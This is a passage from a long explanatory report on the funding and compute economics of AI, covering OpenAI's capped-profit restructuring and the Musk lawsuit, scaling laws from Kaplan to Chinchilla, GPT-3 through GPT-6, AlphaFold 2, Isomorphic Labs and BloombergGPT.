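The founders discussed a for-profit company through the summer of 2017. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman noted that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later he proposed keeping the nonprofit until the end of the year and then starting a for-profit business in AI research and hardware. They also considered a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips. On the night of the *Dota* win in August, Musk told them it was time for the next step.

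They could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares and the job of chief executive. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He accepted that his control would be temporary, and expected to have a quarter of the votes once the board grew to 16. In mid-September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

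Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what success would mean. OpenAI existed partly to prevent any one person from controlling artificial general intelligence, and the terms gave Musk a way to gain that control. They questioned Altman's motives too, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

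Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to leave or carry on as a nonprofit, and said he would stop paying until they committed to staying. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and running costs.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He had rejected a proposal to raise money by selling a digital currency. By early February he preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would pay for the research. OpenAI says this would have brought it a budget of $1 billion at once. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board later that month.

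In December 2018, Altman sent Musk an update saying that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew fast. Musk replied on 26 December that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". He gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change.

OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while defending itself in a lawsuit, so they show Musk at his most eager for a for-profit company. But he wrote them years before the suit, and they leave little doubt that he thought charity could not pay for the work.

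### The capped-profit company

OpenAI had decided in 2018 to create a for-profit subsidiary, and it announced OpenAI LP in March 2019. OpenAI's *2019 Form 990*, its tax return for that year, gives the purpose as raising investment in compute and talent quickly. Investors could buy a share of future profits, but OpenAI limited what they could earn. For the first investors the limit was 100 times the money they put in:

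payment to investor = the smaller of (share of profits) and (100 × investment)

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million. The investor's returns are capped at $1 billion. If the investor's share of profits comes to $400 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it comes to $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. If OpenAI never makes a profit, the investor may lose the whole $10 million.

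A cap that high would seldom affect anyone, because an investor would have to earn more than 58% a year to reach it in ten years. Such a cap makes sense only to people who believe, as the founders did, that artificial general intelligence might produce far larger profits than any company had ever made. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and abandoned the caps when it restructured in 2025.

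The rules about control probably mattered more in the early years. The nonprofit's board governed the partnership, and OpenAI's *2020 Form 990* states that the duties in its charter came before any obligation to make a profit. The managers could put all the partnership's cash back into research and owed investors nothing if it never made money. Altman told Musk in October 2022 that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

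Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, seven and a half times what donors gave in five years and more than DeepMind spent in 2018. Scott had been among the doubters 18 months earlier. He testified in 2026 that most people at Microsoft had still been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, according to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). But Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI, and OpenAI told it that more data and computing would make its systems far more powerful. Unlike the old discount, an investment also gave Microsoft a financial interest in the results.

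### Did the cost make the change necessary?

OpenAI's case for restructuring is that donations would not cover the research it was about to do. Its best year for donations brought in $50 million, while the next *Dota* project alone would have cost $300 million at list prices. Microsoft had refused to keep subsidising machines when it got nothing in return. The staff had seen their program improve as they added compute, and Google had far more of it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that the company had to restructure to compete with DeepMind. Musk's own emails support their claim that OpenAI needed more money.

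Some of the founders' statements support the opposing view, that OpenAI could have kept going on donations. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, and that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to were willing to donate, though they were much keener to invest. The 5,000 GPUs that Sutskever wanted in 2017 would have cost at most $18 million in the first year, which donations could have covered. At the end of 2018 Altman thought there was enough money for two years. According to its accounts, OpenAI held about $19 million in cash and had spent $51.5 million that year, so he was presumably counting money that people had promised but not yet paid.

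The cost also depended on OpenAI's goal. OpenAI needed billions because it wanted to match Google at building general AI. Its founders could have chosen a more modest aim, such as a charity that studied AI safety or published research on smaller models with $50 million a year. Musk objected mainly to who benefited. Deseret News (2026) reported that he told the court OpenAI "can't have it both ways" by taking free money and the good name of a charity while its leaders grew rich. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

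There is strong evidence that OpenAI needed investors to keep up with Google, but much weaker evidence that it needed the particular terms it chose. Computing costs did not determine how much equity the staff should get or how high to set the cap. Karan Girotra, a Cornell professor quoted by AM 870 The Answer, thinks that nonprofit money can build big things, but that AI was then a risky investment. A high cap was one way to compensate investors for that risk.

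### The verdict in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk founded a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted $150 billion in damages paid to charity, Altman removed, and the 2025 restructuring reversed, which had turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI replied that his gifts came without conditions. It also argued that the gifts were not legally his, because he had sent the money through Y Combinator and two charitable funds that were free to spend it as they chose.

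On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier. In March 2019, Musk had read a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP and asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

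The Decoder reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limits. They did not decide whether Musk's dealings with the other founders had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In late July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that xAI had gone to the Ninth Circuit over a separate case about data-centre trade secrets, but for the charity case it reported only Musk's promise to appeal.

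## Experiments that made the case for larger models, 2018 to 2022

In May 2018, three months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems built since 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, took more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. If compute had doubled every two years, as it roughly had from 1959 to 2012, the increase over the same period would have been sevenfold.

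The staff had two methods for estimating the computation used in a training run, and applied both to AlexNet. The first was to count operations. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as that pass, and training used 1.2 million images 90 times each. The second method was to multiply the hardware's speed by its running time. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days, at an assumed third of their peak speed. Both methods give about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

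OpenAI aimed to estimate compute to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a quantity that has grown 300,000-fold. The choice of systems is a bigger weakness, because the staff picked famous results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. The trend therefore describes the experiments that used the most compute rather than AI research in general.

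Faster chips explained some of the growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars. OpenAI thought the absolute limits were far away, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. But at constant prices, $5 million growing tenfold a year would reach half that amount, $500 billion, in five years. Carey (2018) raised the same difficulty two months later in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

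Training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months well before anyone ran out of money. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a later post that added newer systems to OpenAI's chart, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with the ten or so that the trend implied. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied more than 500 times as much.

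OpenAI had also measured only what went into the systems. Its staff wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably, but they did not show by how much.

### A power law for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied that measurement for one kind of system. The team, most of them at OpenAI, trained Transformers to predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. They scored each model by its loss:

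loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in 20 would have a loss of about 3. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, which no model can reach on real text because writing is not fully predictable.

The researchers varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the network, how much text it could process at once and how much it processed before each adjustment to its parameters. Most runs used text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted, and lasted for 250,000 adjustments, each based on about half a million tokens.

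Shape mattered surprisingly little. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and each followed a power law as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For compute, with the best choice of model size, the fit was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million.

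The table applies this to an invented model that costs $100,000 to train and has a loss of 3, assuming the price of computing stays the same.

| Cost of the training run | Loss |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 3.00 |
| $1 million | 2.67 |
| $10 million | 2.38 |
| $100 million | 2.12 |
| $1 billion | 1.89 |
| $10 billion | 1.69 |
| $100 billion | 1.50 |

The first improvement, of 0.33, costs an extra $900,000, while the last, of less than 0.2, costs an extra $90 billion. A laboratory that wants to keep improving at the same proportional rate therefore has to multiply its spending each time. If it adds the same amount every year, its improvements will shrink.

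Better methods offset some of the cost of larger runs. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that new training techniques and better data make a run of given quality about three times cheaper each year, so two years of research would make it roughly nine times cheaper. Competitors benefit from most of the same improvements, though, so a laboratory that keeps the saving will probably fall behind one that spends it on a bigger run.

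Loss fell discouragingly slowly as compute grew, but the trend held over eight orders of magnitude, so a company about to spend millions on a large run could do small ones first and forecast the result. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why this worked. They also calculated that the law had to fail somewhere, because their separate trends for compute and data contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The loss there would be about 1.7, and they guessed that a Transformer might by then have learned everything it could reliably learn from text.

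"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending most of a larger compute budget on model size. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. It should also stop training when the loss is still some 10% above the lowest the model could reach.

### GPT-3 as a test of the idea

OpenAI tried this on a large scale within months. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 from 2019. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens and reported the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They were more interested in the model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt than in lower loss. They reasoned that a model learns many skills while predicting text, and that if loss falls smoothly with size, this ability might grow smoothly too.

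The usual method at the time was fine-tuning. A company that wanted to classify customer complaints would collect thousands or tens of thousands of labelled complaints and adjust a trained language model's parameters on them. It would collect another set for the next task. With GPT-3, the researchers instead left the parameters unchanged and wrote a prompt containing an instruction, usually between 10 and 100 worked examples, and the case they wanted solved.

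OpenAI tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets with no examples in the prompt, with one and with many, and trained seven smaller models for comparison, the smallest with 125 million parameters. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, which was the best score any model had achieved without looking up the answers. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, and larger models gained more from having examples in the prompt.

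GPT-3's results were uneven. It did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence followed from another. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that fine-tuned systems still beat it on SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two standard language benchmarks. GPT-3 may also have seen some of the test questions during training, since its training text came largely from the web. Brown and colleagues checked for this, found little effect on most datasets, and marked or left out the results they did not trust.

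GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do three-digit sums with a single set of parameters, whereas DeepMind had needed a separate network for every Atari game. A customer with a new task could write a prompt instead of paying people to label examples. A specialised model might still do the task better, but the improvement now had to justify the cost of building it.

### Chinchilla and the division of the budget

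DeepMind's large language model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and, like GPT-3, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether DeepMind could have trained a better model with the same compute.

There is a simple rule for how much compute a Transformer takes to train. For each token, the network uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. So

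training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can therefore train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best balance. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute at nine levels and tried a range of model sizes at each. At every level the loss fell as models got larger, then rose, because the compute ran out before the largest models had trained on enough text. As compute increased, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, a lab should train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text.

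They also fitted a formula to all their runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training.

DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much text. By the rule above, its compute was

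6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The same rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, but DeepMind's more careful count was 6.3 × 10²³, and the researchers treated Gopher's and Chinchilla's budgets as equal. A Chinchilla-sized run on H800 chips would cost a little under $1 million at $2 per chip-hour, according to the training-cost formula in the first section. The losses in the table below are rounded values calculated from the fitted formula using each model's size and amount of training data. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks.

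| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited training | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench score | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Gopher was already so large that adding parameters would hardly have improved it, and its lack of training hurt its performance five times as much as its limited size did. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four. It also beat GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on the same test. DeepMind estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.7 trillion training tokens, over 12 times as many as OpenAI had used.

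Kaplan and colleagues had reached the wrong result partly because they used the same training schedule for every model. The adjustments made to a model during training start large and shrink towards the end, and a model does best when they finish shrinking just as its training text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues judged shorter training by looking at models partway through a long schedule, when the adjustments were still too large, so short runs looked worse than they needed to. Their models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that the best model size grew more slowly at higher budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two sets of scaling laws directly by training a model of each recommended size with the same 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller model, which followed their own laws, performed better.

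Chinchilla's laws have problems too. DeepMind analysed its training runs in three ways, and the resulting estimates of the best model size for Gopher's computing budget ranged from 40 billion to 70 billion parameters. It compared only two large models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and used a different method of adjusting the parameters for Chinchilla. That method improved smaller models by itself, so some of Chinchilla's advantage probably didn't come from how the budget was divided between model size and training data. The fourfold difference in size is still the obvious explanation for most of it.

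OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), both found that loss falls smoothly as compute rises. Their results differed on how to divide compute between model size and training data, but this did not weaken the case for spending more. If anything, the Chinchilla results made large training runs look more worthwhile, because earlier runs had wasted part of their compute.

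Chinchilla's smaller size also lowered the cost of serving customers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Chinchilla needs roughly a quarter of the compute that Gopher does for the same answer. After generating about 4.2 trillion tokens, Chinchilla would have used as much compute on answering as on training. A lab that expects heavier use than that has a reason to make its model even smaller and train it on more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, even though reaching a given loss this way takes more training compute.

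### From lower loss to greater ability

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether low loss would lead to better results on useful tasks. The whole commercial case for scaling depends on the answer, because customers do not pay for low loss itself.

Chinchilla is good evidence that models with a lower loss also perform better on tasks, at least on average. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large test collection and did better on nearly every kind of task. The loss comparison alone would be weak evidence, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which might have included more of the test material. Such overlap is less likely to explain the exam results. GPT-3 and its smaller versions show the same pattern, since models of the same design did better on the benchmarks as their size increased.

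Although the average rose, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, scoring 32% against 37%, and in formal logic. Nobody could have predicted from a 0.06 fall in loss that the MMLU score would rise by nearly eight points, let alone which subjects would improve.

OpenAI published a much longer series in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of several models before any further training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI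 reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so they are not comparable with Kaplan's or Hoffmann's.

Pachocki thinks lower loss is the main source of new abilities, but he says nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. This is a serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to pay for the next training run, because the scaling law predicts the loss but they have to guess what that loss will be worth.

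Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the figures show lower loss caused better mathematics, because OpenAI was improving everything else at the same time and the two would have appeared together anyway. He also notes that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than lower loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

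Low loss is a useful sign of ability when comparing models that a lab has trained in similar ways, but it poorly predicts how good a finished product will be.

### The dispute over returns

Researchers agree that returns diminish when measured by loss. Kaplan and colleagues said so, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each doubling of size or data cuts the loss by only a few per cent. Hoffmann's formula predicts smaller gains than Kaplan's because it includes a minimum below which the loss cannot fall. Making Chinchilla and its training text each 3.16 times larger would take ten times the compute and lower the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.86. That is a fall of less than 4%, compared with 11% under Kaplan's law.

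Defenders of scaling reply that total loss is the wrong measure. Much of it comes from text that no model could predict, such as which of two equally good words a writer chose. The same tenfold increase removes 29% of the loss above the floor of 1.69, which is the part a better model could remove. Kaplan and colleagues anticipated this argument, suggesting that even a small decrease in the distance from the floor might improve quality significantly. OpenAI repeats the argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, though it admits that it does not know the floor for its own data.

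Small improvements can also matter more in long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job 13% of the time. At 99%, it finishes 37% of the time. Halving the error rate makes the model almost three times as useful, and a customer may be willing to pay accordingly.

The example assumes that step accuracy improves, which does not follow from the scaling laws. The laws also do not show how much a finished job is worth. Sceptics are right that each further cut in loss costs a multiple of the last, but supporters are also right that its value may grow. Whether the value grows faster than the cost depends on products and customers, which experiments on loss cannot measure.

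### Reasoning, GPT-5 and GPT-6

Since 2022 the labs have found another way to use compute. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks. The model writes out its reasoning, often at great length, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which DeepMind also used for its game programs, but here it is applied to a model that has already learned a great deal from text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023.

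The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't account for the effect of reasoning at length before answering. As OpenAI acknowledges, such reasoning does not reduce a model's loss on ordinary text, but it makes the model far more capable. It also moves some of the cost from training to use. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer does about 41 times as much computation as one that writes only the answer.

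Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out just before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reasoning training. Until about September 2024, labs typically spent 100 times as much compute on learning to predict text as on all later training. Tripling the later training therefore added little to the total cost, and with the new techniques it helped at least as much as tripling the text-prediction training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let a lab cut text-prediction training by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. In its rough illustration, the cost of text-prediction training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training stays at $2 million.

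OpenAI could have applied the same training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the results would presumably have been even better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. It also requires good problems, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in programming. The comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5.

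Expanding reasoning training could improve models at low cost only for a short time. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, labs could increase the compute for this training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a reasoning stage that began at 1% of the main training run would equal it in eight months, and further increases would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

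The available information about GPT-6 fits that forecast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas, and the first for which earlier models helped substantially with the training. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days and estimates that it cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU per hour. If all 100,000 chips were used throughout the run, had the same peak speed as an H800 and averaged 15% to 35% of that peak, they performed about 1 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 200 to 600 times Chinchilla's compute. The figure would be higher if OpenAI used newer chips.

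The first stage of training has also started to matter again. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, after nearly three years of little change. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's contributions to the work. He expects further major abilities when the loss reaches about 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Jensen Huang expects the next model to need 400,000 of the chips that his company, Nvidia, sells.

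## Systems built for one task or one field, 2018 to 2026

In the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Training it took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, a small fraction of the computing used to train GPT-3. Some special-purpose systems have cost more. Bloomberg's language model for finance cost an estimated $2.67 million to train, and Waymo has needed billions of dollars to automate driving.

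### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known amino acid sequences. AlphaFold 2 was built to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen from a protein's sequence.

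DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein structures released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures found by experiment. The program also searched databases of more than two billion sequences for relatives of each protein in other species. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that these relatives are useful because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, a pattern the first AlphaFold also used.

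The network keeps two tables, one of the related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Its 48 blocks of layers use each table to update the other, so that evidence from mutations gradually becomes evidence about position. The pair entries have to be consistent with a real object in space. For any three amino acids A, B and C,

distance(A, C) ≤ distance(A, B) + distance(B, C)

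so the network updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangle. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves and turns each one into place. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

Known structures were scarce, so the researchers made more training data. They had an early version of the network predict about 350,000 structures that nobody had determined, kept the predictions it was most confident in, and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of these and experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably.

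The contest, CASP14, was a blind test. Every two years, the organisers of CASP collect structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and give the entrants only the sequences. One measure of error is

error = √(average of (distance between predicted and true position)²)

calculated along the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-predicted 5%. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8. On the organisers' summed score, AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 and the second-placed team 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The first AlphaFold had won by a smaller margin in 2018, with 52.8 against 36.6 on the proteins that had no known structure to use as a template.

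AlphaFold 2's accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and it was much weaker on proteins that take their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. But predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids took only about a minute on one GPU, not counting the search for relatives.

### The costs outside AlphaFold's training bill

A TPU of that generation has two cores, so the 128 cores were 64 chips, and running them for 11 days took about 17,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate in the first section's examples, that would cost $34,000. DeepMind trained five final networks as well as the early one. Even if all six had needed a full run, the total would have been about 100,000 chip-hours, or $200,000. AlphaZero's Go run had used 16 times as many chip-hours as that total.

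Salaries cost far more than training. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors. If 20 of them worked on it full-time for the two years between the contests, at the median pay of $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues used, their pay would come to about $13 million, or 65 times the generous $200,000 estimate for training. That estimate also excludes failed designs and the smaller runs that led to the final one.

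DeepMind's general research also helped AlphaFold. David Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on AlphaGo and the Atari program, are co-authors of the paper. The network uses attention, the technique at the centre of the Transformer. A biology start-up could have hired good people and rented 64 chips, but it would not have had colleagues like these or a parent company willing to cover its losses in the meantime.

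The largest cost missing from AlphaFold's training bill is that of the data. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) stresses that AlphaFold depended on decades of experimental work on protein structures. If each of the 100,000 structures had taken one person only six months, the archive would represent 50,000 years of work. DeepMind could download it for free. Few fields have such an archive, so AlphaFold's training bill is a poor guide to what a similar breakthrough would cost in most others.

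### From AlphaFold to Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use this research to design drugs. Hassabis runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that the company had no outside investors until March 2025, when it raised $600 million. It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total at $7.7 billion. Alphabet invested in all three rounds.

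Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, reports that Isomorphic Labs' drug design system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, at predicting how drugs attach to proteins in the hardest cases. On a test of how antibodies attach to their targets, IsoDDE scored about 76%, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE secret, whereas DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 openly.

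Most of the work of making a medicine comes after the prediction. Chemists must make the molecule and test it for safety, and then doctors must test it on people, often for years. Isomorphic Labs had given no drug to a human by August 2026. Hassabis had aimed to start trials by the end of 2025, and Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) reported that the company now expected its first trials by the end of 2026. In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it would spend the new money on larger biological models, its drug candidates and facilities for clinical development.

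Isomorphic's income so far comes from drug companies. Eli Lilly paid $45 million at the start of their partnership and could pay up to $1.7 billion more if the work succeeds. Isomorphic also works with Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. The $7.7 billion is mostly a bet on drugs that don't exist yet, so calling it the cost of a protein model would be misleading.

### BloombergGPT and the models that overtook it

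Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced a language model for finance in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with about 50 billion parameters and a training collection of 708 billion tokens. Slightly over half of the collection came from Bloomberg's archive of financial documents, and the rest was general text.

*FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival open project, puts the training at 0.65 million GPU-hours and $2.67 million, or about $4.10 per GPU-hour. By the rule from the previous section, one pass through the whole collection would take

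6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (7.08 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a little over a third of Chinchilla's compute. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, 15 times as much as BloombergGPT.

BloombergGPT beat the open general models that Bloomberg compared it with, some of them much larger, but GPT-4 was a harder test. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan, tried OpenAI's models on eight financial datasets in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The table gives results for four of the datasets, with up to 20 examples in the prompt. The last row is the percentage of correct answers, and the others are F1 scores, which drop when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

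| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | A model trained on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial posts are positive or negative | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about the gold price | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 69 |

GPT-4 had its largest lead on the questions about company reports, which need several steps of arithmetic and reasoning. On these questions, a larger model's greater ability evidently helped more than knowing financial vocabulary. BloombergGPT remained slightly better at finding names.

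The comparison is a little unfair to Bloomberg. Its model was private, so the researchers had to rely on Bloomberg's published scores and could not give both models identical prompts. The test sets were public, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. BloombergGPT could also do things the tests did not measure, such as turning a plain-language request into a query in Bloomberg's own database language. Still, a firm deciding in mid-2023 whether to train its own financial model had good reason to hesitate. "FinGPT" adds that financial information goes out of date quickly, so such a firm might soon have to pay for training again.

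The last column supports specialising in a single task rather than a whole field. Models trained on one task, most of them hundreds of times smaller than BloombergGPT, beat it on all four tasks and beat GPT-4 on two. BloombergGPT's focus on finance lost it the benefits of scale, but it was still too broad to match a good classifier trained for one task.

### Why driving costs billions

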